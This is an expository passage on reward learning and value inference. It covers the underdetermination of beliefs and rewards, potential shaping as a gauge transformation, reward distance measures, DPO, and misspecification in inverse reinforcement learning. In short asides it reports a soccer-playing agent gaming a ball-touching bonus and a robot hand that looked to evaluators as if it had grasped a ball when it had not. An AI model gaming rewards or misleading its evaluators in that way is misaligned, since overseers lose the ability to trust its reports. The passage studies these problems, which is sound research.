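Suppose an agent goes to the library every day except Friday, when it goes to the kitchen. At least four pairs of beliefs and desires are compatible with this behavior.

| Reward | Planner | What an assistant maximizing the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the library, 0 for the kitchen | Picks the higher reward, but slips up on Fridays | Take the agent to the library every day |
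| 1 for whichever room it enters that day, 0 for the other | Always picks the higher reward | Take it to the kitchen on Fridays and the library otherwise |
| 0 for everything | Follows the timetable whatever the reward is | Anything |
| −1 for the library, 0 for the kitchen | Picks the lower reward, except on Fridays | Take it to the kitchen every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Their proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Moving the radiator revealed which goal each of the two robots had, but further observation can't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy. They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function would make its shortfall at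 least half the largest possible shortfall.

It's natural to reply that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
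2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into the pair that always succeeds or the pair that ignores rewards. So these unwanted pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. The pair we want says which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For a human being this takes a lot of information that the policy doesn't contain, so this pair is more complex.

The pair with the reversed reward needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the pair we want.

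The third step is a conjecture, supported by evidence about human judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, they gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

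Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program. They assume that a reasonable language can briefly express operations such as "reverse the sign" and "choose the largest". This is plausible, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Researchers have tried several stronger assumptions. One is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This fails when the errors are systematic. Another treats biases as a good use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They think some "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason are unavoidable. People must already share such assumptions,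 since they often agree about what others want.

The four pairs pose more than one kind of problem. Engineers often describe a controller as minimizing a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and this doesn't change the controller. The pair with −1 for the library could be the intended pair in the language of costs. It becomes dangerous when someone takes the reward out of that pair and gives it to an assistant that maximizes reward. A rule that higher numbers stand for what the agent tends to pursue would prevent this. But no choice of sign will settle whether Friday's trip to the kitchen is a mistake, because the first two pairs differ on what would be good for the agent.

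Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity test also applies to descriptions of behavior, not of the brain that produces it. If the brain has separate parts that evaluate outcomes and make plans, a short description of the brain might point to a different pair.

### Every system has an interpretation

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance when we explain what something does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study a mathematical version of this for a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. They interpret the system by imagining an environment with a signal for success. The interpretation fits if the system's behavior maximizes the probability that success happens at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents both what the system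 believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though some are trivial. For instance, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, no behavior is better than any other, so every behavior counts as optimal.

A theorist might try to exclude these cases by requiring an interpretation under which only the system's actual behavior is optimal. This requirement isn't enough to identify agents, because all deterministic systems meet it and no others do. For any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which the slightest departure from its actual behavior would make success impossible. We could then interpret a thermostat as believing that it must do exactly what thermostats do or fail forever. Random behavior can't meet the requirement, because if a mixture of behaviors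 is optimal, each behavior in the mixture is optimal too.

McGregor and colleagues also describe an example in which two good interpretations disagree about what the system believes. The system's first step has a 90 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the system moves to situation X, and if it fails, the system moves to situation Y. The system can't tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y, action B would bring the first one. The system should choose B because only one success counts, so its next action doesn't matter if it is in X.

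Under one interpretation, the system is certain after the first step that it is in Y. It updates its beliefs on the input it received and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it probably has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. Under another interpretation, the goal is different, and the success signal can occur only once. The system can then update by ordinary Bayesian filtering, revising probabilities using only what it has observed and done. It is now 90 percent confident that it is in X, but it chooses B because it can no longer succeed in X.

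At the start, each possible policy has the same chance of success under both interpretations, so no behavior could favor one over the other. Yet the agent is certain about Y under one interpretation and 90 percent confident in X under the other. Bayesian updating therefore can't be a purely behavioral test of whether a system has beliefs, because the result depends on which goal the theorist attributes to the system.

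Limits on memory change some of these results. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. Making the same choice at every exit fails, because she either takes the first or misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a one in four chance of success. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem the best policy is random and has no interpretation that updates by value-laden filtering.

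They see the variety of interpretations as a strength, because they regard the intentional stance as something an observer chooses to take. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet explain why some interpretations are better than others. For example, it would rarely be useful to explain an animal's behavior by its belief that acting in any other way would be disastrous. They suspect that the missing explanation will involve limits on what a system can compute or remember.

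### Different notation or different minds?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related doubt in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had probabilities and utilities. Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume from the start that the agent maximizes expected utility.

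In Zynda's example, we replace each probability p with 9p + 1. Probabilities of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather both become 5.5, while certainty becomes 10, so the numbers for rain and dry weather sum to 11 instead of matching the number for certainty. We then change the decision rule so that the agent multiplies the new number for each state by the utility, subtracts the utility, and adds the results. "Library if wet, kitchen if dry" gets (5.5 × 2 − 2) + (5.5 × 1 − 1) = 13.5, which is nine times its old value of 1.5. Every other act's value is also multiplied by nine, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

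Philosophers have used representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify rules of rationality, such as the rule that degrees of belief should be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that the theorems do neither, and that the accounts of belief and utility based on them are either inaccurate or uninteresting. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* also criticizes decision theorists for rarely distinguishing between justifying claims about rational belief and measuring what someone believes. A theorem might help us measure an agent's beliefs, once we have assumed enough about the agent, without explaining what beliefs are.

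Elliott offers a way to tell when two descriptions differ only in notation. He compares belief to length. We normally add lengths, so a 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank make 5 metres. But we could record a length of m metres as 10 to the power m and multiply instead, so the same planks would give 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The planks haven't changed, and the laws about them are equivalent once we rewrite them for the new numbers.

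For decision theories, Elliott requires a translation that leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, with separate rules for beliefs and utilities. Each rule must always turn equal old numbers into equal new numbers. Zynda's 9p + 1 passes this test. The redescription with rain at 0.8 fails because it turns the library's single utility of 2 into 1.25 on wet days and 5 on dry days. Elliott concludes that this redescription describes a different psychology. Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation seems to fail for a similar reason, since a proposition's new probability depends on its utility as well as its old probability.

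Elliott also considers a description that splits an agent's probability into a degree of belief and an attitude to risk. The degree of belief is the square of the probability, and the attitude to risk takes the square root before the agent decides. A probability of 0.5 becomes a belief of 0.25, which the risk attitude turns back into 0.5. Elliott says we can read this as a different psychology, in which the agent has a real attitude to risk, or as a more detailed account of what the single probability represented. On either reading, 0.25 doesn't mean what 0.5 meant before.

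Zynda had suggested that a feature of degrees of belief is real only if all the rival representations share it, which seemed to leave only the order of the degrees. Elliott replies that the two ways of recording length don't share addition, yet "twice as long" is meaningful. To use invariance as a guide to what is real, we should look for features that stay the same across scales of one format, and translate between formats instead of keeping only what they share.

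Elliott's test assumes that beliefs are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. He contrasts this realism with constructivism, the view that probabilities are a way of summarizing preferences. A constructivist sees no meaningful difference between giving rain a probability of 0.5 and giving it 0.8, if we adjust the utilities to match, so the choice between those numbers is surplus structure. For a realist, at most one of them is right about this agent, and we can't tell which from its choices. The mathematics is compatible with both views. Realism seems more reasonable for a robot that stores its forecasts separately from its rewards and also uses the forecasts for other tasks, while constructivism fits a robot that looks up its choices in a table.

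### Charity, naturalness and convention

A realist still needs a way to choose between descriptions. Philosophers often appeal to charity, the principle that we should interpret an agent as mostly reasonable. Suppose a weather service with a perfect record announces a 30 percent chance of rain. The agent now gives rain a probability of 30 percent on the even-odds description, and 63 percent on the description that started with rain at 0.8. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but charity favors the first, because the second requires the agent to distrust an excellent forecast by exactly enough to cancel out its odd indifference to wet days.

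Considering which desires are natural leads to a similar conclusion. It would be strange for an agent to care four times as much about everything when a coin lands tails, and we would want a reason before attributing such a desire to it. We do have a reason to think an agent values an umbrella more when it rains. So the rule that utilities never depend on the state is too strict, and a modeller has to judge case by case which dependencies make sense.

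These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they don't come from the choices. They work fairly well for people, perhaps because the interpreter and the person have similar minds. Applying them to a machine is riskier, since training can produce desires or errors that would seem unnatural in a person. Observing the machine's behavior across many tasks and examining its internals can reduce the need for such assumptions.

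We could also treat the division between beliefs and desires as a convention and fix it by choice, as physicists fix a gauge. A modeller might stipulate that utilities never depend on the state, calculate the probabilities that follow, and make no claim about what the agent really believes. This does no harm if she only wants to predict the choices the model covers. Analysts who use risk-neutral probabilities do much the same.

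The convention causes trouble when someone wants to change the agent. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves time worth 1 but might hit someone. One version of the robot gives a collision a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of 500, while another gives it a probability of 1 in 100 and a loss of 50. Both calculate an expected loss of 0.5, so both take the shortcut. If the true probability is 1 in 100, correcting the first version's estimate raises its expected loss to 5, and it stops taking the shortcut. The second version already has the right estimate, so to change its route, the engineer has to raise the loss it assigns to a collision.

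## Which parts of a reward function are real?

A reward function assigns a number to every step an agent takes. Much of this detail can change without affecting which policies are best, even though it makes a reward function seem to describe the agent's goals more fully than a utility function does. For example, potential shaping adds terms to the rewards based on a number for each state. This leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can give the highest immediate reward to a step that the agent should never take.

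### Potential shaping

For example, an agent moves between two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or move to the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, so the best policy is to stay in A and move from B to A.

Now give A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. Shaping adds to each step's reward 0.9 times the potential of the state where the step ends, minus the potential of the state where it begins.

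| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

After shaping, the reward for entering B is nine times the reward for staying in A. Staying in A is still the best policy because it has the highest return, which is the discounted total of reward. Someone who read the shaped rewards as a list of what the agent values would wrongly conclude that it is strongly drawn to B.

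| Behavior | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Start in A and stay | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | 10 |
| Start in A, move to B and stay there | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Start in A and move at every step | 0 | 9 − 9 + 0.81 × (9 − 9) + … = 0 |
| Start in B, move to A and stay there | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −10 + 9 = −1 |
| Start in B and stay | 0 | −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 |

Shaping leaves every return from A unchanged and lowers every return from B by 10, so moving from B to A still returns 9 more than staying at B.

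The general proof is short. Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s, and suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The terms that shaping adds to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

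In slides for *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues describe shaping as moving reward in time. It works like a loan at a fair rate of interest. The agent receives 9 when it enters B. A reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, so the agent owes 10 by the next step. It loses 1 for each step it stays in B and 10 when it leaves.

If the task ended after one step, the agent would escape the debt and prefer B, because moving there would give a reward of 9 and staying in A would give 1. For tasks that end, researchers therefore require the potential to be zero in every final state. Adding a constant to every reward can also change behavior when a task can end. In the endless two-state task, adding 1 to each step is harmless because it is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 in both states. But suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it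 finds the exit. If we add 2 to each step, the robot gains 1 for every step it stays inside, so it will never leave. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring people's goals from their travel choices, states that, in general, constant shifts are harmless only when something else controls the length of the episode.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They proved that it preserves the best policies, and that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to do so without some knowledge of the environment. They also traced some well-known failures in reinforcement learning to bonuses that don't come from a potential. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball. The agent may learn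 to keep touching the ball and backing away forever, because backing away doesn't subtract the bonus.

### The comparison with gauge transformations

Jenner and colleagues developed a version of calculus in which shaping is a gradient. They represent an environment as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible step. A potential assigns a number to each point, and a reward function assigns a number to each arrow. The gradient of a potential assigns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the arrow from s to s′, which is the term shaping adds. Adding up discounted rewards along a path corresponds to a line integral in ordinary calculus.

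A force field is conservative if the work it does depends only on where a path starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all endless paths from the same state have the same return. They prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. They also define a curl, which compares two two-step routes with the same start and end. For example, an agent in A can stay there for two steps or go to B and back. These routes have returns of 1.9 and 0 under the original rewards, and 1.9 and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the shaped rewards, so the difference remains 1.9. Similarly, gauge transformations in electromagnetism don't change the magnetic field, which is the curl of the vector potential.

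Their comparison with mechanics goes further:

| Mechanics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Possible configurations of a system | States |
| The path the system takes | The best trajectory |
| Lagrangian | Reward function |
| Action (the total of the Lagrangian over time) | Return |
| Gauge transformation | Potential shaping |

In mechanics, a system follows a path whose action stays the same, to a first approximation, under small changes that keep the endpoints fixed. Adding the rate of change along the path of some function of position and time to the Lagrangian changes the action only by the function's value at the end minus its value at the start. Since the endpoints are fixed, this difference is the same for every path, so the system takes the same path as before. The intermediate values cancel just as they do in the proof for rewards.

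Ng and colleagues had shown that potential shaping is the only safe addition for someone who knows nothing about which steps are possible. In practice people know something, for example that a robot can't jump across a building. The comparison led Jenner and colleagues to prove that shaping remains the only safe addition given such knowledge, as long as no two destinations from a state are tied to the same single action. They acknowledge that the analogy is far from perfect, because time in mechanics is continuous and classical systems don't involve chance.

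### Choosing one reward from each class

A researcher can't easily compare two reward functions if each has infinitely many equivalent versions. Jenner and colleagues therefore pick the member of each equivalence class whose divergence is zero at every state, and they compare this choice to fixing a gauge. The divergence at a state is the weighted sum of the rewards on the arrows leaving it minus γ times the weighted sum of the rewards on the arrows entering it. Each class has exactly one divergence-free member, which is also the member with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards.

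The weights are a free choice, and they affect the answer. The table shows five reward functions for the two-state task, all related by potential shaping.

| Step | Original | Potential of 10 for B | Divergence-free, equal weights | Divergence-free, ten times the weight on staying in A | Staying always pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | −0.28 | −0.85 | −10 |
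| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.22 | −0.69 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0 |

In every column, an agent that starts in A does better by 10 if it stays than if it moves to B and stays there. This difference is part of the agent's preferences, up to the choice of unit, but the reward for any single step is not. Jenner and colleagues point out that equal weights are not a neutral choice when the states are continuous, since "equal" then depends on how one measures position.

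The last column sets the reward of one action to zero in every state, a common approach in econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses an econometric normalization alongside one from machine learning. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalization to pick one reward from each class. Such conventions are useful for calculation but easy to misread. The first and last columns describe the same agent, even though the first seems to describe one that enjoys A and the last seems to describe one that gets nothing from being in A and hates to leave it.

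*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) takes a more practical approach and searches each class for the version that is easiest for people to understand, by some chosen measure. If the easiest version were the one with the fewest nonzero rewards, the search would return the original column. Being easy to understand is a good reason to print the original in a manual, but it doesn't show that the agent stores its goals in that form.

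### What each kind of evidence determines

So far, the evidence about a reward function has been which policies are best under it. Other kinds of evidence leave different features of the reward function undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what a researcher with unlimited data could learn about a reward function from each of several sources.

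Their catalogue needs one more transformation, which they call S′-redistribution. It is any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to the library or the kitchen with equal probability, a reward of 2 for arriving in the library and 0 for the kitchen gives the same expected reward as 1 for either. Redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible steps in any way.

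| Evidence | Changes to the reward that leave this evidence the same |
|---|---|
| A Q-function (the expected return from each action in each state, given how the agent acts afterwards) | Redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy (better actions are more likely, but mistakes occur) | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| All the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
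| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above, and positive scaling |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the changes for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, and positive scaling |

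We can infer little about a reward function from its optimal policies. In the two-state task, suppose the agent also gets a reward of 0.5 each time it stays in B. An agent in B can then get 5 by staying there, but it can still get 9 by moving to A, so the optimal actions are the same as before. But the two reward functions rank suboptimal policies differently. For an agent that starts in A, settling in B and moving back and forth forever are equally good under the original reward, while under the new one settling is worth 4.5 and moving back and forth is worth 0.

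An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks the better of two actions with odds of e^(βd) to 1, where d is the difference between their best achievable returns and β measures the agent's reliability. In A, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 8.1, so with β = 1 the agent stays about 87 percent of the time. Shaping subtracts the same number from both values, so the choice probabilities don't change. If we double every reward, the difference doubles and the agent stays 98 percent of the time. But a researcher who doesn't know β can explain the higher figure equally well by doubling β instead, so the agent's choices identify the scale of the reward only relative to its reliability.

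People who compare whole trajectories can reveal something about potentials that no policy can. With the original rewards, starting in A and staying is better by 1 than starting in B and moving to A. Giving B a potential of 10 raises the difference to 11. An agent never chooses between starting states, but a person shown two recordings can compare them. Like the wire that Maxwell imagined running into Faraday's vessel, the recordings connect situations that were separate, which makes a previously undetectable shift detectable.

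Comparisons of fragments reveal more, because someone can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. This fixes the reward of every possible step, but only if the comparisons are noisy in a known way. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals which fragment is better, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress that what noise reveals depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The bell-curve assumption behind the utilities fitted to language models has the same weakness.

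If two reward functions fit the data and would give the same result in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the researcher uses. Suppose she has observed a Boltzmann-rational agent and wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Potential shaping and redistribution are the only changes her data can't rule out, and neither affects optimal policies, so she can use any reward function that fits. Noiseless comparisons aren't enough for this purpose. Values of 0, 1 and 4 for the cellar, the kitchen and the library produce the same ranking as 0, 3 and 4, but a coin toss between the library and the cellar is better than the kitchen under the first set and worse under the second.

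This rule improves on the advice to ignore whatever the evidence leaves open, because it takes into account how the model will be used. It also implies that anything calculated from an ambiguous object inherits the ambiguity, so no analysis of a policy can recover what the policy doesn't determine. Combining sources helps only if they leave different things open, but Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar things open within a single environment.

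### Measuring the distance between rewards

Developers often train an AI system on a reward function fitted to data, and they want to know how far it is from the intended one. Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) gives misleading results. In the two-state task, the original and shaped rewards are 13.5 apart, while the original reward and its exact opposite, which gives −1 for staying in A, are only 2 apart. By this measure, the harmless change is far worse than the disastrous one.

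Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, which removes shaping before comparing rewards. To standardize the reward for a step, it adds γ times the average reward for steps that start in the state where this step ends, subtracts the average reward for steps that start in the same state as this one, and then subtracts a constant. The averages contain the same potentials as the reward, so the potentials cancel. If all steps between the two states are weighted equally, the original and shaped rewards both become 0.725 for staying in A, −0.725 for moving to B, 0.225 for moving to A and −0.225 for staying in B. EPIC then computes the correlation between two standardized rewards, which removes the effect of scale. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

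In the two-state task, these standardized numbers measure how much better or worse each action is than picking an action at random, if the agent acts randomly from then on. This makes them less arbitrary than a raw reward, though they still depend on using a random agent as the standard of comparison.

In most environments, EPIC's averages include impossible steps, such as jumping from one end of a building to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on steps unlike those in its training data, so the averages may be meaningless. It proposes DARD, which takes account of how the environment works. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses some steps outside the training data and can turn a reward function into one that isn't equivalent to it.

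*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignore redistribution as well as shaping. Each one replaces both reward functions with standard representatives, divides each representative by its size and measures an ordinary distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from switching to a policy that the wrong reward function ranks at least as high, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

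Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. They also prove that any distance with both guarantees agrees with theirs up to constant factors. Choosing a different representative can therefore change the distance between two reward functions, but not from zero to a positive number.

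Sample-based estimates of the distance can be much too high. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is zero, but their estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the opposite reward. They attribute the error to noise that could only push the estimate up. The estimates were still in the right order, but a developer who saw only the 0.9 might conclude that two equivalent reward functions represented different goals.

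### Rewards in language model training

Companies train language models on people's comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In the standard approach, a developer first fits a reward r(x, y) to the comparisons, where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from a reference model.

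In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues use the redundancy in r to skip the first stage. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same trained model. Each class contains a reward of the form

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the trained model's probability of giving the answer and π_ref is the reference model's. A developer can therefore train π on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

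Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The trained model should give the better answer with probability 0.88. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same probability. In both cases, the formula β log(p(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)) assigns the answers 0.57 and −1.43, which are still 2 apart. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses another representative, β log p(y|x), which omits the reference model. This assigns the answers −0.13 and −2.13. So if someone reports that a language model's own probabilities give an answer a positive reward, the sign comes from the choice of representative.

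This redundancy is potential shaping in a task with only one step. The prompt is the starting state, the potential of the final state is zero, and the added term is minus the potential of the prompt. The rule about intended use applies here too. A developer who wants the best answer to each prompt can ignore the shift, but one who compares scores across prompts, perhaps to find the questions a system handles worst, is relying on numbers that the comparisons don't determine. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that the model of comparisons doesn't change under shifts that depend only on the prompt. Ratings on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt could help determine these shifts.

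*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the shorter method is guaranteed to produce the same model as the standard one only if an implicit assumption holds, and that this assumption can fail. Two reward functions in the same class are equivalent whether or not it holds, because their equivalence follows from the subtraction alone.

### When the model of behavior is wrong

The catalogue assumes that the researcher knows the agent's discount factor, how the agent expects its actions to turn out, and how its choices depend on its rewards, but she usually has to guess these. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how many unknowns there are with how many numbers a policy provides. For two states and two actions, its formula gives 11 unknowns, but the policy provides only 2 numbers.

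In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for the standard models of behavior, any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for errors about how the environment works.

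For example, suppose a researcher sees an agent in the two-state task always head for A and stay there. She assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the real one is 0.89. Under her assumption, the agent's behavior fits both the original reward and the version shaped with a potential of 1,000 for B. The shaped version gives 1 for staying in A, 900 for moving to B, −1,000 for moving back and −100 for staying in B. With the real discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel out. Moving to B and staying there now has a return of 900 − 0.89 × 100 / 0.11, or about 91, while staying in A has a return of about 9. If she gives the shaped reward to an assistant that uses the real discount factor, the assistant will take the agent to B.

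A change to the reward function can be surplus for one discount factor and have real effects for another, so a researcher must settle the discount factor before deciding what counts as surplus. By contrast, an error about the agent's reliability is harmless in the Boltzmann model because it affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate also find that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. Part of the reason is that a reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny remainder that determines how policies are ranked. Reversing that remainder reverses the ranking, but it hardly changes the choices of an agent that often makes mistakes.

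These results describe the worst case. A researcher has no reason to pick a potential of 1,000 when a much simpler reward fits, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, if the true reward is still in the set. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors, but a better model reduced them. It also explains that a false reward function is acceptable for making a robot imitate an expert, if the imitation is good, but not for learning what the expert is trying to achieve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not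 be the agent's own.

Mistaken beliefs can also distort what people report about an AI system. In an early experiment, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Even if the researcher knows those beliefs exactly, the evaluator's values can remain ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator values grasping the ball and keeping the table tidy, but in every video she believes both happened or neither did. A score of 3 could then mean 3 for the ball and 0 for the table, or 1 and 2. The ambiguity disappears if she also sees videos in which she believes only one happened.

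### Where the gauge analogy fails

Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but it can change how quickly an agent finds them. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that, for agents that store a separate value estimate for each state, shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimates equal to the potentials. Giving B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0 therefore has the same effect as starting the agent with estimates of 10 for B and 0 for A.

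The effect is clearest for an agent that has learned nothing yet and looks only one step ahead. With the potential of 10 for B, it moves from A to B for a reward of 9 instead of staying in A for 1. It then stays in B, because a reward of −1 is better than the −10 for moving back to A. If the potentials are instead 10 for A and 9 for B, which are the best returns available from each state under the original reward, then staying in A and moving from B to A each give a reward of 0, while moving from A to B gives −1.9 and staying in B gives −0.9. The same agent now makes the best choice in both states.

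A reward in training is a signal that a computer sends to the learning system, and the training records show which version it sent. A Lagrangian, by contrast, is part of a physicist's description of a particle, which doesn't have to learn its path. The potential is therefore surplus in an account of which policies the finished agent should prefer, but it is a real cause in an account of how the agent learned. The two accounts can overlap because developers usually stop training before an agent has found the best policy, and what it does at that point may depend on the potential.

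The real part of a reward function includes more than which actions are optimal, and the analogy also fails if it suggests otherwise. Suppose the two-state agent is rewired so that the "stay" action moves it and the "move" action keeps it where it is. An agent that follows its old list of optimal actions will leave A at the first step and then remain in B forever. An agent that still has the reward function can work out the new optimal actions. It will get the same answer from the original and shaped rewards, because shaping is harmless in any environment with the same discount factor. (Other changes that are harmless in one environment may not be in another.) Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would perform, even in environments that were not used for learning it. Discarding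 electric potentials still leaves the fields, which determine how a new charge will move, but keeping only the optimal actions doesn't leave enough information to work out what the rewired agent should do.

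## Is the boundary between agent and environment a fact or a choice?

In every model so far, someone had already decided where the agent ends. The robot was the agent, and the doors, rooms and radiator were its environment. But a modeller could count the robot's camera as part of the environment, since it only supplies pictures to the program, or count the engineer who updates the program every week as part of the agent.

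Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency always requires choices like these. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They take their four conditions for agency largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each one requires a prior choice.

| Condition | Prior choice | Example |
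|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs | Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person |
| Source of action: the system's actions originate in the system | Which causal variables to consider | A wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, but a bird flaps its own wings |
| Normativity: the system has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that goal |
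| Adaptivity: the system's inputs affect its outputs | Which changes in behavior count | A policy picks different actions in different states, but always by the same rule |

Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame. They conclude that agency is always relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary, though they acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. The second conclusion is doubtful, because some frames may be better than others.

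### Moving the boundary

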